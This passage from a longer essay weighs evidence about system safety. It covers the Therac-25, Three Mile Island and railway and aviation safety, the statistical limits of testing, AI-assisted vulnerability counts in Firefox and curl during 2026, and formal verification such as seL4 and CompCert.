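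It is debatable whether the original protocol failed. Paulson (2022) points out in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham and Schroeder offered their service to users who "choose to communicate securely" and never assumed that one of those users might be the enemy. Paulson is right about the specification, but anyone who used the protocol on a network that strangers could join was still exposed to the attack.

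### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The ciphers in everyday use have no proof of secrecy like the one for the one-time pad. Most public-key systems rely on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring the product of two large prime numbers. Their users assume that nobody will find a much faster method while the secrets still matter. The evidence is that many capable people have looked for one and failed.

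On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. They name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Smaller findings had come in July, when researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of the common cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected systems in use.

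The remedy is to replace the mathematics. NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different principles, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Three days before the announcement, eight technology companies backed a faster move to the standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

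The findings are strong evidence that a system can survive many attacks and still have a loophole. They are weaker evidence for the budget claim, because the companies see no immediate threat to the public and outsiders can't estimate what an attack would cost without knowing the method. Replacing a cipher also protects less than replacing a lock, because an eavesdropper who has stored old messages may still be able to read them.

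### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose, even though nobody had attacked the machine.

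The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, assigned much of their work to software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded any software errors that testing had missed, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found no justification for that figure. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns.

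Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses from Therac-25 radiation therapy machines between June 1985 and January 1987. Eleven of the machines had been installed. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, changed it to "e" for electrons, and finished editing within the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose that was lower than prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler patient died five months later. A second patient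 there received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

The sixth accident, at Yakima, had a different cause. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and skipped the check when the counter was zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass, but it could only hold numbers up to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. By then, AECL had planned changes in response to the Tyler accidents. Its quality assurance manager said they would have prevented this accident too, but nobody had installed them yet.

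The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses kept blowing whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, and traced this to their unusual ways of correcting entries. Independent circuits had kept the beam off each time. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

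The American regulator doubted that it could find every remaining fault in the software, so it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. Coding errors like the Therac-25's are an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner point out that most such accidents come from requirements that leave out some situation, so a program can do exactly what its specification asks and still hurt someone.

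### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had backup pumps, automatic shutdown and a thick containment building. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to its second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as it should have, but its fuel still gave off heat. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left two valves closed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours.

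The design assumed that operators could tell from their instruments what was happening. But the control-room light for the relief valve went out when the controls signalled the valve to close, even if the valve stayed open. Another instrument seemed to show that the cooling system was too full. The operators had been trained to avoid this, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had come on automatically. About half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

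Plants later installed indicators that showed the valve's actual position, and operators received better simulator training and procedures that started from symptoms instead of a presumed cause. The industry also set up an institute to share operating experience, which plants had shared far too little before. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that this could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

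### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as the leading example in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little chance to pause or improvise. A university is complex but usually has time to sort out a muddle, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so several small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

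Perrow also argued that no way of organising the staff solves the problem. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, while a tightly coupled one needs strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, added late as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Safety devices can also encourage people to take more risks, as when ships with radar sail faster in fog. But removing them made the Therac-25 dangerous, so the effect of a device must depend on its design. The safety circuits on the earlier Therac-20 did one simple job and did not rely on the software they were guarding against.

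Critics of the theory often object that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also doubted that Three Mile Island fits the theory, because better management could have acted on the warning from Davis-Besse and prevented the accident. Perrow accepted that many famous disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, did not result from unforeseeable interactions.

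Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini gave a different answer in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), drawing on their group's studies of air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. In quiet periods, these organisations followed the normal chain of command. When work became intense, people with the relevant skill took charge, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone switched to a rehearsed plan. If this is right, an organisation can combine central control with local judgement by switching between them.

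The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, so Sagan looked for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

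In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber's flights over the area were a safety measure. If contact with the base was lost, the crew was meant to check whether the radar was still there. A crash on the base could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber that served as its backup, and looked like an attack.

Sagan found many such incidents, and also found that military organisations often hid them or drew the wrong lessons. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieve good results and had never claimed that they could not fail. Sagan's cases show that the system was less safe than its record suggested. It is harder to say how close any of them came to war, because in each case something or someone stopped the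 sequence.

### Designs that have largely held

On early railways, a signalman could set the points for one line and then clear the signal for another. Interlocking, which John Saxby patented in an early form in Britain in 1856, connects the levers so that unsafe combinations are physically impossible. A junction where a branch leaves the main line might have one lever for the points and one for each line's signal, which gives 2^3 = 8 combinations. Four are safe: both signals at stop with the points set either way, the main signal clear with the points set for the main line, and the branch signal clear with the points set for the branch. Notched bars between the levers block the other four. Parliament made interlocking compulsory on passenger lines in 1889.

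Railway engineers also designed signals so that most failures would stop the trains. In a track circuit, a current runs through the rails and holds a switch in the position that allows the signal to show clear. A train's wheels divert the current, and the signal changes to stop. A broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect, which causes delays but not collisions.

These protections have limits. In 1988, a technician left an old wire loose during rewiring near Clapham Junction. It touched a terminal and fed current to the switch, so the signal failed to turn red behind a train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. The inquiry led to stricter rules on testing and working hours. Interlocking also can't make a driver obey a signal. In 1999, a driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and 31 people died. Britain then finished installing equipment that automatically brakes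 trains at many signals. From February 2007 to August 2020, no passenger died in a train collision or derailment on Britain's main-line network.

Commercial aviation's record is more of a problem for Perrow's theory, because he classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while aircraft became more complex.

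An aircraft can't stop when something fails, so designers try to make sure that it can keep flying. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can fly on one engine. The industry also learns from accidents, and increasingly from near misses. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the US government opened a confidential system through which any pilot could report such incidents.

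Even the aviation industry can repeat an error. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. One aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the model only after the second crash. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to limit how often and how far it could push the nose down.

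Few permitted states and a safe way to stop explain much of railway signalling's success, but not aviation's. Both industries, however, investigate accidents publicly and can require changes across a whole fleet or network. They also repeat similar operations millions of times, which gives them many small failures to learn from.

Most of these operations also involve people who want the journey to end safely. Aviation was much less prepared for the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who flew the aircraft into buildings. Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out with such a door and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have prevented other hijackings, but they also gave a dishonest pilot a new way to stop others from intervening.

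### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of accidents, however long, can't show what share of designs fail, or how often, because it leaves out the designs that didn't fail. It includes the Therac-25 but not the many medical machines that never gave anyone an overdose, since those don't become the subject of famous papers.

Failures can also go unnoticed or unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the regulator knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. Adversaries often have a reason to hide their successes. Germany, for example, kept using its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War while Britain was reading many of the messages.

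A long run without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, but often a loose one. If each use has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* puts the machine's successful uses before its first overdose in the tens of thousands. Even 30,000 uses without an overdose would have been compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, far above the 10^-11 in AECL's analysis.

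The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones. The clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. During that time its operator became faster at typing and correcting entries, until she could finish within eight seconds, which was fast enough to trigger the fault.

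## Counts of the defects left in software in use

The Therac-25's tens of thousands of harmless treatments were far too few to support the failure rate its maker claimed. Software that runs continuously has the same problem, except that the evidence is measured in hours of operation instead of uses. Supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes far more hours.

### What testing can establish

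The limit of about 3/n for n failure-free uses has a counterpart for running time. If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which equals 5% when λt = ln 20, or about 3. So after t failure-free hours, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/t.

Testing is practical for supporting modest claims about reliability. Three thousand hours of testing without a failure, or about four months, support a rate below one failure in a thousand hours. But aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about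 4.7 billion hours, and if programmers corrected the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have a new program with no test record.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for a way around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) but found none. Some engineers predict future failures by fitting a curve to past ones, which become rarer as programmers repair faults. Butler and Finelli showed that such models still need an impractical amount of testing. Another idea is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the programs fail independently, which is just as hard to establish by testing.

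Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. Suppose the person starts with no view about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, their belief in each value is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over those beliefs gives t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. A person can reasonably believe the failure rate is much lower than the test alone suggests, but only on other grounds, such as the simplicity of the design or a proof.

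These results limit what testers can know about a system, but they don't show that it has a fault. A perfect program and one that fails once every 100,000 years would almost certainly produce the same test record. The results are a good reason to distrust a figure like AECL's, but they don't support the necessity claim.

They also don't carry over to adversaries, who choose inputs to make the software fail. A browser's failure rate per hour of normal browsing is a poor guide to how well it will resist attack. Security researchers tend to count vulnerabilities instead, and to ask whether they are running out.

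### An early answer from OpenBSD

If a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities, every repair should leave fewer to find. But Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), found no clear sign in public records that years of finding and patching vulnerabilities had improved software.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have a reputation for auditing their code. They examined the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions, and worked out when the faulty code had entered the system. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities had been there since before that period began.

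Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over the period, and the decline was statistically significant. The decline was slow because half of the vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found. About 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since before the first, so there was still plenty of old code to search.

On this evidence, OpenBSD became more secure with age. But nobody had recorded how hard people were looking for defects, and part of the decline may reflect waning interest. Search methods also changed only gradually in those years, and a stock of defects can seem nearly exhausted because people have already found the ones that the available methods can find.

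### Estimating what remains from overlap

Software engineers can estimate the number of defects in a program by having two people search it independently and counting how many defects both find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first reviewer finds n1 = 40 defects, the second finds n2 = 30, and m = 12 of these are found by both. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the other defects, then the 30 defects they found are about 30% of the total, N. This gives N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different defects between them, so about 42 have not been found.

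The estimate is too low when both reviewers look in the same places. A program might have 50 shallow defects and 950 deep ones. If each reviewer finds 40 shallow defects and no deep ones, and both find 32 of the same ones, the formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. This is the number of shallow defects and leaves out the 950 deep ones. The estimate is too high when reviewers specialise in different parts of a program, because they will find few of the same defects even if the total is small.

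AI models trained on much the same data may well miss the same flaws. If two of them find the same flaws, that is weaker evidence that few flaws remain than the same overlap between, say, a model and a person who works in a completely different way.

### Firefox in 2026

Methods of finding software defects changed abruptly in 2026. Early in the year, developers of the Firefox browser searched its code with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that a single bug of this kind in a well-defended program would have been a red alert in 2025.

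Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite" and that it is at last becoming possible to find them all. The company had previously thought it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, and had aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited money could afford them. It used to accept the patching claim and dispute only the budget claim, but it now disputes both.

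The argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and can spend months of skilled human work finding it. If a machine can cheaply find everything that a skilled person can, the attacker loses most of that advantage. Mozilla had seen no kind of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, and the model had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover wholly new kinds either, because people designed Firefox in modules that other people could understand. That forecast rested on a few weeks' experience, and the next few months partly tested it.

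Mozilla has changed how it counts vulnerabilities, which makes its numbers harder to follow over time. Software makers usually list vulnerabilities under CVE numbers, which are entries in an international catalogue. Mozilla used to group many of the memory errors its own staff found under one number, as in its security notice for Firefox 146.0.1 (Mozilla, 2025). This probably explains why Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026), a bulletin that seems to cover Firefox 150, lists only 41 vulnerabilities. By October 2026 Mozilla was issuing a separate advisory for every bug, as *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (Mozilla, 2026) explains.

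The table compares these bulletins with an earlier one, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025120939* (2025), and with three news reports: eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026).

| Date | Version | Vulnerabilities listed | Memory errors found by staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
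| 9 December 2025 | Probably 146 | 13 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
| 21 April 2026 | Probably 150 | 41 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
| 13 October 2026 | 158 | 77 | Separate | eSecurity Planet |
| 27 October 2026 | 159 | 167 | Separate | Security NEXT |
| 24 November 2026 | 161 | 110 | Separate | OpenNET |

The eightfold difference between the first and last rows does not show that Firefox became eight times worse in a year. The last three rows use the same method, but they show no clear trend, and three releases are too few to establish one. They also cover shorter periods than the earlier rows, because Mozilla began releasing versions more often in September. Its list of advisories shows a new main version every two weeks in October and November.

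Many of the flaws were still serious. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 as high and none as critical. A high rating generally means that a malicious page could steal data from other sites, or insert data or code into them, during normal browsing. After the April clean-up, another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, identified 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla rated high, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be among the flaws in Firefox 158 that Mozilla credits to Amy Burnett, a researcher at OpenAI.

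Firefox 161, the latest main version at the start of December, fixed 110 vulnerabilities. Most were memory errors, which fits Mozilla's forecast that better AI models would find more flaws of familiar kinds. A smaller update a week earlier fixed two flaws, both of which Mozilla had found itself (Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026)).

In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn against judging security by CVE counts alone. Companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they discover themselves. A company that searches hard and publishes everything it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

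### curl in 2026

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers use it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about thirty billion installations. It has about 176,000 lines of code, far fewer than Firefox.

Its developers had been using AI tools for months before they received a report from Mythos in May 2026, and those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the developers accepted only one, which they rated low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that the documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug.

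Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), from later that spring, warned that curl still had undiscovered security problems. Researchers were sending more than one report a day, and the developers had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for the June release, a record for the project.

Based on the running totals in curl's release notes, the April release had 8 security fixes, the June release 18 and the early September release 9. The developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest, which may explain the lower count in September. Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 fixes for version 8.23.0, released on 14 October.

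One of those 22 was rated high severity, the second-highest of curl's four levels. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. The flaw could make curl keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. That attack needed so many conditions to coincide that Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's new scanning service.

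The flaw was in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic. The Mythos report in May had covered that code and found no memory errors anywhere in curl. Either the scan missed the flaw or somebody added it afterwards, so the clean result in May did not guarantee that the code was clean in September.

Anthropic's service sent its first large batch in November, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the developers' verdicts:

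- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and the suggested repair would have created the vulnerability that it warned about.

The curl developers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools often try strange combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, and the developers now treat more of the resulting problems as ordinary bugs. This lowers curl's count, while Mozilla's change raised Firefox's. Even so, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 by the time of the November post. In April Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

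#### The age of new finds

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggested a better measure than a count of defects. If tools can find almost every flaw, they should soon run out of old ones and find only those that programmers have just added. The age of newly found vulnerabilities should then drop towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too.

Neither had happened by the end of April, and Stenberg concluded, "I don't think we are close to zero bugs yet." In his weekly email of 8 May 2026, he reported that curl's vulnerabilities were on average eight years old when they became public, with a median of seven years and a fairly stable trend. He acknowledged that one project is a weak basis for statistics.

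The measure is good, but it changes slowly because it averages over every vulnerability in the project's history. curl had published 188 by then. If the next 22 had all been brand new, the average would have fallen only from eight years to about seven. A graph of only the latest finds would show a change much sooner.

A successful clean-up would also tend to produce a high average age, because finders would be uncovering the oldest flaws. A high average age shows that old flaws remained until recently, but not how many are left.

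### Exhaustion or better finders

The number of flaws a search finds equals the number present times the share it can detect. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. A weak tool finds 2% of them, and the developers fix those 20. A much better tool then finds 28% of the remaining 980, or about 274. The second count is almost fourteen times the first, even though the fixes made the program slightly safer. Something like this probably happened between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150, although the actual number of flaws and the shares detected are unknown.

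The number of flaws found can therefore rise while the number left in the software falls. But the rise does show that earlier counts were a poor guide to what remained. In its older record, for example, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in about 28 years, or nearly seven a year, and each had stayed hidden for about eight years on average. If seven enter the code each year and each stays for eight years, between 50 and 60 should be present at any time. The developers confirmed about 60 more between the April release and late November, and the reports kept coming. The estimate is crude because curl has grown and its developers have changed how they classify flaws, but it is probably too low mainly because it includes only flaws that the older finders eventually noticed.

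There are also signs that curl has fewer flaws left to find. The first Mythos scan of curl found less than earlier AI tools had, which Stenberg attributed to those tools having already removed the easier bugs. In November, only 5 of Anthropic's 45 claims held up, and none was serious. Stenberg also noticed that different researchers now often submit detailed duplicates of each other's reports. This could mean that few flaws are left, but people using similar tools would also tend to find the same flaws, which is the weakness of the overlap method.

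The serious flaw in September is evidence against the idea that only trivial flaws remain in curl, and the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are stronger evidence against the same idea there. The evidence so far suggests that better finders have affected the counts more than any decline in the number of flaws left, though that could change quickly. A clearer test would be to run the same model on the repaired code, with the same instructions and computing budget. If it found almost nothing, few flaws that it could detect would remain, and a different kind of finder could then check how many it had missed.

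### The effect of new code

Mozilla's statement is true of a program that doesn't change, because a finite amount of code has a finite number of places to correct. But Firefox and curl keep changing, and Stenberg points out that developers add flaws when they add features and sometimes when they repair other flaws.

In a simple model, developers add *a* vulnerabilities a year and finders remove a fraction *f* of those present. The stock of vulnerabilities, *S*, stops changing when additions equal removals, so *a* = *fS* and *S* = *a*/*f*. If developers add 20 a year and finders remove 10%, the stock settles at 200. If better tools let finders remove 50%, it settles at 40. The stock never reaches zero while developers keep adding vulnerabilities, but it can become small.

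In this model, the number of flaws found each year jumps from 20 to 100 when the better tools arrive, then gradually returns to 20, because in the long run it depends only on how many flaws developers add. The average time a flaw stays hidden, roughly 1/f years, falls from about ten years to about two and stays there. Stenberg's measure of age is therefore more informative than a count.

Developers can also reduce a, the number of flaws they add. Both projects now use AI to check changes before release. Programming languages such as Rust prevent many memory errors, and Mozilla has moved parts of Firefox to Rust, but it can't stop other work to rewrite decades of older code. The benefit varies a lot between programs. Most of the vulnerabilities in Firefox 161 involved memory, but a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81. The original program also keeps changing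 during a rewrite. Someone used AI agents to translate curl into Rust in about three weeks, during which curl's developers made just over 200 bug fixes that the translation lacked.

Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. The optimistic forecast depends on people still being able to understand the code.

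Repairs are also useful only once people install them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, point out that publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update.

The typesetting program TeX is an example in which a is close to zero. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features around 1990 and has since changed the program only to correct errors, in reviews that are now several years apart. He pays a small reward to the first person who reports each error. The 2021 review still found a few obscure errors.

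## Systems built with mathematical proof, and experiments on backup layers

Formal verification can show that software has no errors that violate its specification, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Correcting errors one at a time, as with TeX, can't show that none remain. Engineers have applied formal verification to an operating-system kernel, a compiler and, in 2026, parts of more than a hundred ordinary software libraries. Other people have tried hard to break some of the verified software.

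### A proof about a tiny program

This program multiplies two whole numbers, a and b, by adding a to a running total b times:

```
total = 0
count = 0
while count < b:
    total = total + a
    count = count + 1
return total
```

Its specification is that it stops and returns a × b for any whole numbers a and b, with b at least zero. The proof will assume that the computer carries out each line as written and that numbers can be as large as necessary.

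The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that total = a × count and count is no greater than b.

1. The invariant is true at the start, because total and count are both 0.
2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards. The pass changes the total to a × count + a, which equals a × (count + 1), and count + 1 is the new count. A pass happens only when count is less than b, so the new count is at most b.
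3. When the loop ends, count equals b, so the total is a × b.
4. The loop does end, because b − count falls by one on every pass.

For a machine to check this, somebody has to write each step in a formal language. The checker compares every step with a short list of permitted rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. Checking an invariant is mechanical, even though finding the right one can take ingenuity. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles the question for every program, but it still allows a checker for proofs that somebody has already found. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this division of labour suits language models, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

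Suppose the program runs on a computer whose numbers only go up to 255, like the counter in the Therac-25. It would compute 20 × 13 as 4 instead of 260. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions is false. A better proof would either restrict the inputs to pairs with a product of at most 255 or use the computer's actual rules of arithmetic.

A specification can also be too weak. If this one required only that the answer be zero whenever a is zero, a program that always returned zero would meet it. The actual specification also sets no time limit. If b were 10^18, the program would take about 32 years to finish on a computer that made a billion passes a second, and it would still meet the specification.

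### What people still have to trust

Even when every step of a proof is right, the guarantee depends on several things outside it:

- The specification has to express what people want. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's mathematics papers did not even state the theorem that the paper claimed.
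- The proof's model of the processor, operating system and network has to match the real ones in every respect that matters.
- Any unproved code that the program relies on has to work. The programmer behind *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* fed random data to a verified version of the compression library zlib. This turned up a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The runtime is supporting code that the proof did not cover.
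- The checker has to work. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof of that theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

For this reason, Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the specific properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". Following this advice would have prevented a lot of confusion about the cases below.

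### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS trials

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so a flaw there can expose everything else. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed the main proof for seL4, a very small kernel. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Testing had found 16 defects in that code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144.

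The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions were correct. Later proofs for some processors covered the compiled kernel, so they did not rely on the compiler being correct. They also showed that seL4 stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. They still assumed the hardware was correct, but the Meltdown flaw in many Intel chips let programs read kernel memory whatever kernel was running. In 2018 seL4's developers had to add a workaround.

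seL4 had its most demanding public trials in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Professional attackers had found the original quadcopter easy to hijack, but they couldn't take over the rebuilt one even with its source code.

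On the helicopter, engineers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into compartments, one of which ran ordinary Linux software for a camera. The attackers had six weeks and started with full control of the camera's compartment. They could crash it, but they couldn't escape it or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks disrupted some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, and nobody there broke into it.

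These trials are good evidence against the budget claim, since skilled people with a generous head start failed. But most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and the camera software was vulnerable by design. The engineers needed a proof only for the part that kept the compartments separate, so the result depended as much on the layout as on the proof. Six weeks is also a short time compared with the life of an aircraft. And a proof about software can't stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

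### A verified compiler among ordinary ones

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that translation preserves a program's behaviour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

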